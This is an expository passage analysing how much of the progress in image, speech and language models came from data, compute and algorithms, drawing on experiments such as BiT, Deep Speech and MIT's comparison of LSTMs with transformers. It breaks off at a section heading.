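There is little evidence from images that a network's design leaves the exponent unchanged. Hestness and colleagues tested only ResNets of different depths and widths on images, and compared more distinct designs only in language and speech. In predicting words, for instance, two kinds of recurrent network had exponents of 0.066 and 0.070. Vision transformers seem to be an exception. Karpathy's miniature transformer did worse than a convolutional network on 7,291 digits, while large transformers match or beat convolutional networks on billions of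 photographs. Two power laws with the same exponent never cross, so transformers probably gain more from additional data.

### Why more images can fail to help

With an exponent of 0.309, 250 times as many images should have cut top-1 error by 82%, but Sun and colleagues found a cut of 8%. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Big Transfer (BiT)* that the benefit of more images depends heavily on the size of the network and the length of training. They trained ResNets of several sizes on three datasets and then fine-tuned them. The largest, with 928 million weights, gave these results on ImageNet.

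| Training images | Passes | Images processed | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (contest) | 90 | 115 million | 81.3% |
| 14.2 million (full ImageNet) | 90 | 1.3 billion | 85.4% |
| 300 million (JFT-300M) | 40 | 12 billion | 87.5% |

Training on the largest dataset removed a third of the errors. But a ResNet-50 could do worse after training on 300 million images than after training on 14 million. Anyone who tested only that network might have concluded that more data was useless. Larger networks helped little when trained only on the contest's images.

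More images also failed to help without more compute. Standard training on the contest's dataset processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. When Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a network on the same number of images from the full ImageNet collection, it did worse than one trained on the contest's images. It did better only when it processed three to ten times as many. On JFT-300M, one network seemed to make no progress over eight GPU-weeks, but it had clearly improved after eight GPU-months.

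Even with a large network and long training, error fell much more slowly than in the Baidu experiments, with an exponent of only about 0.07 from the first row of the table to the last. One likely reason is that most of the added images show things outside the contest's 1,000 categories, and many have wrong labels. Another is that little of the remaining error could be removed. When Kolesnikov and colleagues had people review the best network's mistakes on ImageNet, the reviewers clearly preferred the official label in only 19% of cases.

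The content of a dataset can matter even when the number of images is the same. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a switch from JFT-300M to a collection of three billion images. The network trained on the larger collection was better even before the other had completed one pass through JFT-300M. Up to that point, both had trained on the same number of different images, so the early advantage must have come from which images were used or how they were labeled.

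### The share that needed new images

These results can be used to estimate how much of the progress since AlexNet needed larger datasets. The largest BiT network reached 81.3% with the contest's images and 87.5% with JFT-300M, so the extra images added 6.2 of the 24.5 points gained since AlexNet's 63%, or 25%. Later methods reached higher accuracy with the contest's images alone. The best NFNets reached 86.8% without extra images and 90.3% with them, so the extra images added 3.5 of the 27.3 points gained since AlexNet, or 13%.

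On a logarithmic scale of error, which gives more weight to late gains, the two shares are 37% and 23%. All four figures are on the high side for data because the calculation adds data last. The shares measured in points are close to the 12 to 28% that Erdil and Besiroglu assigned to data in their comparisons with networks trained on larger collections.

### More images or better ones

Most of these experiments increased compute along with data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, held compute fixed in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained networks to match images with their captions, using 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs. Each network processed 100 billion pairs, counting repeats, so the smallest dataset was used 100 times and the largest once.

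| Test error | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no training on its categories | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Guessing where photographs of household items come from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

On ImageNet, the first tenfold increase in data cut error by four points and the second by only 0.7. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 and 100 billion pairs across the standard tests. Error kept falling on the geographic test, probably because the larger collection contained more examples of things rare online. The small gain from more data on ImageNet is therefore partly specific to ImageNet, and data would account for a larger share of the improvement on tests with rarer content.

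Much recent work studies which images to use. For *DINOv3*, a network that learns without labels, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta started with 17 billion Instagram images and compared training on the raw pool with training on selected images. Each run processed about 820 million images, so differences in the results can't be due to compute or the number of images processed.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on plant and animal species |
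|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8% | 70.1% |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Chosen for similarity to existing datasets | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Mixture of methods | 87.2% | 87.0% |

The gain on ImageNet is partly circular, because the mixture takes a tenth of its training batches from ImageNet and the similarity method selects images like those in existing datasets. Clustering, which only makes the pool more varied, added just 0.6 points on ImageNet. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticizes such selection as too focused on benchmarks and recommends two billion images with minimal filtering. But on species recognition, clustering alone added 11 points, so selection can help a great deal without favoring images that resemble the benchmark's.

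Two papers differ on what matters most. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports large gains from better data alone, with the design, training recipe and compute held fixed. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that a network trained on 161 million images matches or beats networks trained on about ten times as many at tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image. It credits the training objective, since its method of selecting images was simpler than its competitors'. The first result is stronger evidence because only the data changed.

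### The ages of datasets and algorithms

A separate argument for the importance of data comes from *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross on the website Edge. The essay compares the dates of six well-known AI successes with those of the algorithms and datasets behind them.

| Success | Algorithm and its age in years | Dataset and its age in years |
|---|---|---|
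| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken news articles and other texts, 3 |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 | 8.6 million documents, 1 |
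| GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 | Collection of over 50 Atari games, 2 |

On average, the algorithms were 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that old algorithms often go unused until a good dataset appears. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a similar argument about language models, crediting each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data.

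A list of successes leaves out datasets that led to nothing for years. The full ImageNet collection came out in 2009, yet Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote a decade later that researchers had mostly overlooked it. To learn whether new datasets tend to produce breakthroughs, one would have to start with a list of datasets and count how many led to one.

The choice of dates also biases the comparison toward the essay's conclusion. In five of the six cases, Wissner-Gross uses the date of an early algorithm, although the successful system used a variant of it. GoogLeNet's own design was new in 2014, and it depended on training methods much less than 25 years old. For datasets, the essay tends to use recent dates. For example, Watson's documents included Wikipedia, and their age of one year is counted from their last update. Dating each algorithm by its newest essential part would shrink or eliminate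 the gap.

Compute may also explain the pattern. Cheaper computers and storage make large datasets easier to collect and old algorithms practical to run. If compute were the limiting factor, successes would still combine old algorithms with new datasets. Wissner-Gross gives no dates for hardware, so he cannot rule this out. Two of his cases look especially doubtful, because Moravec had used chess as evidence for the importance of computing power, and the Atari collection is a set of simulators, which generate new data for as long as a computer runs them.

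AlexNet's training run would have taken about 30 years on a typical researcher's machine in 1998. If computing power had kept doubling every year, as Moravec found it did in the 1990s, the run would have taken roughly a month by 2006 and a week by 2009, the year ImageNet came out. Affordable compute was therefore about as new as the dataset, and the dates don't show which of the two had held the field back. Souza (2025), in *How small is big enough*, argues that compute came first, and that open labeled datasets let researchers realize the potential of neural networks once computing power was no longer a major bottleneck.

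## Speech recognition with model, data and size varied separately

In speech recognition, the main dataset was already old when neural networks took over. Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations, and *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces results on it back to 1995. Deep networks clearly beat the older method in 2011 on Switchboard's standard training set, which has about 300 hours of recordings and a catalogue number from 1997. Several groups trained both kinds of recognizer on these hours. The network replaced only one component, so they could leave most of the system unchanged. That makes the comparison cleaner than the one between AlexNet and the Fisher-vector systems, which shared little besides the photographs.

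### What the network replaced

The older recognizers cut a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, a hundred for each second of speech. From each frame they calculated a few dozen numbers, using formulas that engineers had designed to keep what distinguishes the sounds of a language and discard the rest. A hidden Markov model treated each sound as a short chain of states. It could stay in a state for any number of frames, which let it handle both fast and slow speech. A sound changes with its neighbors, so the systems used different states for different contexts, several thousand in all.

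To find the most likely path through these states, the recognizer needed a score for how well each frame fit each state. The older systems computed this score with a Gaussian mixture model, which represented the frames belonging to a state as a blend of bell curves, often dozens per state. A language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, then helped to choose the transcript.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how four research groups replaced the mixture model with a deep network. The network took in several neighboring frames at once and gave a probability for every state of the hidden Markov model. The groups kept the hidden Markov model and the language model, and they trained the network on labels that a mixture-model recognizer had assigned to the training audio. Mixture models gain little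 from neighboring frames, and each of their bell curves learns from only a small fraction of the audio, whereas a network's weights learn from much more of it.

### Both models on the same audio

Hinton and colleagues list Switchboard results that show what each change contributed. A hidden layer is a layer between a network's input and its output.

| Acoustic model | Hours of audio | Million parameters | Word error rate |
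|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 309 | 29.4 | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 43.6 | 26.0% |
| The same, with ten neighboring frames | 309 | 45.1 | 22.4% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 45.1 | 17.1% |
| The same, with recalculated state labels | 309 | 45.1 | 16.4% |
| The same, with two thirds of the weights removed | 309 | 15.2 | 16.1% |
| Mixture model with speaker adaptation | 2,000 | 102.4 | 17.1% |

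On one test set, the best network made fewer errors after training on 309 hours of audio than a mixture model did after training on 2,000. On a second test set the two were level, at 18.5% and 18.6%. The mixture system also adapted to each speaker, went over the audio several times and combined several transcripts. Without these advantages, it would probably have needed more than 2,000 hours to reach its 17.1% error rate on the first test set, so switching to the network probably reduced errors more than using six and a half times as much audio would have.

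When a neural network replaces a mixture model trained on the same hours of speech, the error rate falls by a similar proportion in each study. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013), in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, report a fall from 23.6% to 17.0%, or 28%. Their results come from the same Microsoft experiments as those of Hinton and colleagues, so the two count as one piece of evidence. At Stanford, Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, found a fall from 29.0% to 21.2%, or 27%, on a harder version of the test. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, quote another group's results on that version, a fall from 25.8% to 18.4%, or 29%. The mixture models in these last two comparisons both learned from Switchboard and their error rates differ by more than three points, but replacing them removed nearly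 the same share of the errors.

On other tasks the gain ranged more widely, from 16% for voice searches on Microsoft's Bing to only 9% for YouTube videos and 7% for broadcast news, where the mixture models already used speaker adaptation. On Switchboard, Yu and colleagues found that adaptation cut the mixture model's error from 23.6% to 20.4%, but the deep network's only from 17.1% to 16.4%. The network had apparently learned by itself to ignore most differences between speakers. When both models used adaptation, the network's lead shrank from 6.5 points to 4.0, so more than a third of the original lead came from the network doing automatically what engineers could already do by hand.

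### Depth, and what researchers could afford

Switching from a mixture model to a neural network did not by itself reduce errors. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, a network with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units had an error of 24.2%, slightly worse than the mixture model's. Seven such layers reduced it to 17.1%. A single layer with as many parameters as the seven reached only 22.6%, and widening it to about 16,000 units gained another half a point. If each further half point required the same proportional increase in width, a single layer would have to be more than a million times wider to match the deep network. That figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from two results, but no practical amount of compute would have made up for the missing layers.

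The shallow design still did worse than a deeper one when trained on more audio. Maas and colleagues trained networks on 2,100 hours of audio, and one with a single hidden layer and 200 million parameters had an error of 24.3%, compared with 20.6% for a five-layer network with 36 million parameters.

The benefit of depth also depended on other techniques. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) compared recurrent networks of different depths, all with 38 million parameters. Batch normalization raised the shallowest network's error from 13.6% to 14.4% but lowered the deepest network's from 10.8% to 9.5%.

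Researchers had tried larger networks well before 2011. In *Size matters* (1999), Ellis and Morgan trained large networks on broadcast news, varying both the size of the network and the amount of audio. Increasing the two together improved performance. But their networks had one hidden layer and distinguished only 54 kinds of sound, while later networks distinguished thousands of states. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that enlarging Ellis and Morgan's design further would have improved performance little.

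A typical researcher's machine of 1998 would have needed nearly two years to train the deep version on a single pass through the 309 hours of audio. Training takes about six operations per weight for each frame. With 45 million weights and 111 million frames, one pass takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Sixteen passes would take as much computation as AlexNet's whole training run.

The type of hardware also mattered. Hinton and colleagues note that mixture models are easy to train on a cluster of ordinary computers because the work divides easily among them. Networks are hard to divide this way but ran 10 to 100 times faster on a GPU. So as long as laboratories bought clusters of ordinary machines, their spending helped mixture models more than networks.

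The new algorithms mattered less than researchers first thought. Generative pretraining, which many credited with the revival of neural networks, lowered the error on Switchboard by less than one point. In this method, each layer first learns to model the audio without labels. Carefully choosing the size of the initial random weights shortened training about as much as pretraining did. Maas and colleagues conclude that the new systems closely resemble neural acoustic models from two decades earlier, with more computing power, larger training sets and better optimization heuristics. Their networks typically had 10 to 100 times as many parameters as the early ones.

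These results are some of the best evidence that compute was the bottleneck. The audio and the basic method already existed, and the invention that got the early credit was barely needed. Still, Hinton and colleagues reasonably blame both the hardware and the learning algorithms of the 1990s. Fast hardware made the later discoveries easier, but researchers still had to find out that many layers were worth training, how to initialize them, and that the networks should predict thousands of context-dependent states.

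### More audio and larger networks

Maas and colleagues varied network size on two audio sets, the 300 hours of Switchboard and a combined set of 2,100 hours. All the networks in this table have five hidden layers.

| Acoustic model | Error with 300 hours | Error with 2,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| Network, 36 million parameters | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Network, 100 million | 20.8% | 19.8% |
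| Network, 200 million | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Network, 400 million | not given | 19.1% |

With 300 hours of training audio, the larger networks were hardly better than the smallest because they overfitted. As the networks grew from 36 million to 200 million parameters, the error on the training audio fell from 17.5% to 11.6%, while the error on new audio barely changed. With 2,100 hours, each increase in size helped, though by less each time.

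Going from the small network and small dataset to 200 million parameters and 2,100 hours of audio lowered the error by 1.9 points. More audio alone lowered it by 0.6 points, and a larger network alone by 0.3. The remaining point, more than half of the total, appeared only when both grew. Shapley values split that point equally, which gives 1.1 points for audio and 0.8 for network size.

Replacing the mixture model with a deep network reduced errors far more than adding data or enlarging the model. The error rate fell 9.7 points in total, from 29.0% to 19.3%. The replacement accounts for 7.8 of those points if it comes before the extra audio and 6.3 if it comes after, or 65 to 80% of the improvement. This share isn't purely algorithmic, because a deep network uses nearly all of its weights on every frame, whereas a mixture-model recognizer can skip most of its bell curves.

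Comparisons between the two columns are less reliable than those within a column, because Maas and colleagues also changed the input features, the language model and some training settings. The benefit of the extra audio also varied with the type of call. Half of the test is Switchboard calls and half is harder calls from a collection named CallHome. With the small network, the extra audio lowered the error on CallHome from 27.1% to 24.7% but raised it on Switchboard from 15.1% to 16.2%.

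Model size mattered more at Baidu, where Amodei and colleagues had much more audio. With about 12,000 hours of it, enlarging a recurrent network from 18 to 100 million parameters lowered the error by 27%, from 10.6% to 7.8%. At Stanford, the same 5.6-fold increase, from 36 to 200 million parameters, had lowered the error by 6% with 2,100 hours and by 1% with 300. The Baidu network was of a different kind and started out smaller, so the three figures don't form a precise curve, but the trend is clear.

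The Baidu group also measured the effect of audio, using random samples of their collection and a fixed network with 68 million parameters.

| Hours of audio | Error on ordinary speech | Error on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues summarize this as a power law in which ten times as much audio removes about 40% of the errors. This fits the last tenfold increase, which removed 39%, better than the first, which removed 53%. At the later rate, halving the error takes about 26 times as much audio, whereas halving top-1 error on ImageNet takes 9.4 times as many images. The gains probably slowed partly because the network stayed the same size. Each network could make up to 20 passes over its audio, so compute grew with the amount of audio, and the table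 shows their combined effect.

Training one of the group's largest networks took 16 GPUs three to five days at a combined 50 trillion operations per second. That is 1 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 30 to 45 times AlexNet's total. The group also made its training software seven times faster, which cut experiments from weeks to days and, it says, helped it find better designs. Some of the improvement that a decomposition would attribute to algorithms therefore depended on compute used outside the final training run.

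### A million hours for a small network

*Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (Parthasarathi and Strom, 2019) describes an Amazon test of using far more audio without enlarging the network. The researchers trained a network with 78 million parameters on 7,000 hours of speech transcribed by people, then used it to label another million hours. They then trained a network with 24 million parameters on both sets.

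On the main test, the network trained on 144 times as much audio made 11.6% fewer errors than an identical network trained only on the 7,000 hours. At the rate Baidu found between 1,200 and 12,000 hours, that increase should have removed about 65% of the errors. The gap may be due to the network's small size or to its labels, which came from a network trained on only 7,000 transcribed hours. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the result is consistent with the image experiments, in which a ResNet-50 gained little or nothing from hundreds of millions of extra photographs.

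The extra audio helped most where recognition was hard. It reduced errors by 6.7% on the clearest recordings and by 22% when the device was in one of the awkward positions in a room. This suggests that the million hours of audio were valuable mainly for their variety.

Two experiments with a fixed amount of original audio support that reading. Yu and colleagues trained a network on 269 hours of high-quality recordings, and it got 53.5% of words wrong in telephone-quality speech. When they reduced 197 of those hours to telephone quality before training, the error fell to 29.3%, and the error on high-quality speech rose by less than one percentage point. Hannun and colleagues mixed background noise into 5,000 hours of recordings, which lowered the error on noisy speech from 28.7% to 22.6% and left the error on clean speech almost unchanged.

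### Designs that need scale

*Deep Speech*, also from Baidu, discarded much more of the old recognizer. Its recurrent network turned sound directly into letters, without a hidden Markov model, context-dependent states or a pronunciation dictionary. A language model corrected the spelling and chose between similar-sounding words.

Trained on the 300 hours of Switchboard, this design had an error rate of 25.9%, no better than a good mixture model (25.8%) and far worse than the best conventional deep network (18.4%). Trained on 2,300 hours, it reached 16.0%, then the best published result. Hannun and colleagues also list a conventional system from the Stanford group whose error rate fell only from 20.5% to 19.9% with a similar increase in audio. *Deep Speech* went from 5.4 points behind that system to 3.9 points ahead.

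The 2,300-hour result came from averaging four networks, each slightly larger than the one trained on 300 hours. Averaging five networks had lowered AlexNet's error by a tenth, so averaging probably explains only a small part of the 38% drop. The more important reason is that the older design had knowledge about sounds and pronunciation built in, while the *Deep Speech* network had to learn it from recordings. The new design was an improvement only at a large enough scale, so a laboratory with only 300 hours of recordings would have been right to reject it.

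Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured such a difference directly. They compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that have a built-in memory, on 23,000 hours of voice commands from Amazon's customers. The networks learned to predict the next stretch of sound from what came before. For each design, the lowest loss achievable with compute C followed

L = L∞ + (K / C)^α,

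where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower and K is a constant. The floor was the same for both designs, but α was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving the part of the loss above the floor therefore takes about 63 times the compute with LSTMs and 34 times with transformers.

LSTMs were better at small sizes, so the two curves cross. If they cross at compute C₀, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is

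g = (C / C₀)^(0.197/0.167 − 1) = (C / C₀)^0.18.

With a tenth of C₀, the gain is 0.66, so using the transformer is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. With 1,000 times C₀, it is equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in compute, and with a million times C₀, to a 12-fold increase. How much compute the transformer saves in speech recognition therefore depends on the scale, and the same is true of language models.

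The exponents are uncertain. Droppo and Elibol give no margins of error for them, and a small change in either would change these gains considerably. Their fits to fully trained transformers also imply much weaker effects. In those fits, lowering the part of the loss above the floor by 5% takes 14 times the audio or 25 times the parameters.

It is also unclear how much a lower loss reduces word errors, a question Droppo and Elibol left for later work. Maas and colleagues had already found a case where the two did not improve together. With 300 hours of audio, their 200-million-parameter network assigned 86% of frames to the right state, compared with 66% for the 36-million-parameter one, but the word error rate was nearly the same.

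### From audio to text

Saon and colleagues put the best word error rates on Switchboard at 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. The tests changed over the years, so the size of each improvement is approximate, but mixture models clearly improved a great deal before networks replaced them. Saon and colleagues had stopped seeing gains from mixture models with more than about 10,000 states, but their networks still improved when the number of states rose from 16,000 to 32,000, probably because all the states share the same hidden layers and so each needs less audio.

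Saon and colleagues reached an error of 8.0% through improvements in data, networks and language models. A standard deep network had an error of 11.9% with 262 hours of audio and 10.3% with about 2,000 hours and more states. Combining a recurrent and a convolutional network reduced it to 9.3%. Better language models, trained on far more text, removed the last 1.3 points, almost as much as the extra audio and states had. They cite a 1997 estimate by R. P. Lippmann that puts human error at about 4%, and expected matching it to take several orders of magnitude more training data, along with better networks.

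Some newer recognizers are built around a large language model. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) describes their error with separate power laws for the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute. It cites OWSL, a study of large multilingual speech models, in which these quantities predicted recognition accuracy reasonably well. It also cites work on language models that rank a recognizer's candidate transcripts, in which the share of wrong characters also followed a power law.

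## Language-model experiments that test what "algorithmic progress" contains

The equations fitted to published image and language results attribute any improvement that compute and data don't explain to better algorithms. They also assume that each algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Researchers have since tested both assumptions on language models by training old and new designs side by side and by swapping old and new training text. The results are also relevant to image models, because Erdil and Besiroglu's equation makes the same assumptions, and to speech models, because one of the main findings was first made there.

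### Small gains from most changes

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and reverted one modern component at a time. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

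| Modern component | What it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GELU units | 1.17 |
| Simpler normalization formula | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine decline of the learning rate | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

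Every gain is less than a factor of two, and the gains don't multiply when combined. The MIT group built a "retro" transformer with old-style units, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers displaced, but would have needed 21.7 times less if the gains multiplied.

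Dividing the predicted total by the predicted gain from the later components leaves a factor of about six for the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer, and the measured figures give about the same. The shortfall therefore comes almost entirely from the components added after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component performs worse in a modern network than in the one originally built around it, so removing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Bello and colleagues had found similar interactions among training techniques for ResNets.

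The size of the overlap is less certain than its existence. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the later components may overlap much less than the fitted figures imply.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small networks, and for these the group used published estimates. It put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at 2. In these networks only a few specialized parts process each token (a word or piece of a word), while a dense network uses all its parameters every time. Better datasets might add a factor of 3 and better ways of dividing text into tokens 1.6, both very uncertain. The total is then

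7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76,

which is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 290.

### A gap that grows with compute

To find the missing factor, the MIT group trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The lowest loss L that each design reached with compute C followed

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows as

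C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39,

and ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.4 times larger. Droppo and Elibol had found the same pattern in speech, with a smaller exponent of 0.18.

The experiments themselves show part of this growth. At a loss of 5.3 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and several hundred at 2023 budgets.

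A second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. The older rule is only slightly less efficient with moderate amounts of compute, but the gap grows for very large runs.

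For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues assign to 2023, the reconstruction looks like this.

| Change | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, but much closer to it than 76 is. For developers with only 10^16 FLOP, the same calculation gives a total of about 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have produced over ten years.

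The factor for Chinchilla's rule comes from a formula, not from training runs. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, but many never disclosed how they chose the size of their models.

The factor of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times as large. If the difference between the two designs' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The conclusion that they matter most is therefore more reliable than any of the factors, provided the curves keep their shape.

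The comparison also depends on how good the LSTM baseline was. The MIT group used a single-layer LSTM, which did better than a two-layer one in its tests, and tuned the LSTM's learning rate as carefully as the transformer's. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, and the group admits that a thorough search could have improved the LSTM's exponent.

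Later work suggests that a plain LSTM's poor scaling may not extend to every recurrent network. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with the xLSTM, a modernized LSTM, and reports that the xLSTM performs better. For a given compute budget, the best xLSTM trains on about as many tokens as the best transformer but has more parameters, because it needs less computation to combine information from different words. The plain LSTM may therefore understate what recurrent networks can do, just as the ResNets in early comparisons with vision transformers were weaker than convolutional networks could be. It is still a fair baseline for measuring what the field gained, because the xLSTM's designers knew a great deal that nobody knew in 2012.

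### Tests with somewhat larger models

Before the MIT experiments, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had drawn a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted well-known advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, roughly the same as scale-dependent and scale-invariant. From published results, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. Layer normalization and rotary position encoding, both compute-independent, each gave about a 1.7-fold gain.

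They also trained small versions of GPT-2 with 50 million and 110 million parameters. Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on the ones before it. Multi-query attention and sparse attention are variants that use fewer computing resources, while FlashAttention is a faster program for computing standard attention.

| Addition to the baseline | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million |
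|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two variants classed as compute-dependent hurt the small model and were roughly neutral in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. But the supposedly compute-independent additions became less useful as the model grew, when by definition their gains should have stayed the same. Every run lasted only 50,000 steps, far short of full training, so the larger models were at an earlier stage of learning. The last figure in the table also looks doubtful, because the larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than its baseline (3.418 against 3.542), and by the paper's definition its gain should therefore be at least one.

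In these runs, unlike the MIT group's, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. The product of the first three is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, compared with combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. How much improvements overlap seems to depend on which ones are combined, so no single correction factor will work for every list of separate gains.

Josephson, in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. A reader raised two good objections in reply. First, multi-query attention is meant to make a trained model cheaper to run, which the experiments did not measure. Second, researchers first demonstrated the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10^19 FLOP or less, far below the largest runs today. An advance can therefore help mostly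 at large scale and still be easy to find at a small one. The MIT results fit the second objection, since the transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in tiny models.

### Growth against one baseline and none against another

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each year and no other changes. They take this design to be twice as efficient as a dense transformer at every scale. Its advantage over an LSTM, however, grows by about 63% a year, because the curves of the two designs diverge. If the advantage over the LSTM starts at 1,000, the measurements are as follows.

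| Years of scaling | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 11,500 | 2 |

Researchers will measure rapid exponential progress if they use the LSTM as the baseline and no progress if they use the dense transformer. Both measurements are correct. The growth in the third column comes entirely from using more compute with the same algorithm, which was invented years earlier.

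Researchers cannot use an equation with a calendar-year term to distinguish this growth from a steady flow of new ideas, because compute also rises over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their work on a common capability scale, but had too few results to test for it.

The zero in the last column depends on the doubtful assumption that the gain from mixture of experts is constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research group Forethought, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 for 10^20 FLOP. According to a comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post that announced the MIT paper, many comparisons underestimate the gain because experimenters often train dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same amount of text,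 although the two need different amounts for the same compute. If the gain grows, the rate measured against a dense transformer is above zero, and scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the total.

Forethought also compares efficiency gains with growing and fixed compute, using numbers from the first version of the MIT paper, which differ somewhat from the current ones. From 2017 to 2025, algorithms improved efficiency 21,400-fold if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers.

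### Old and new models on old and new text

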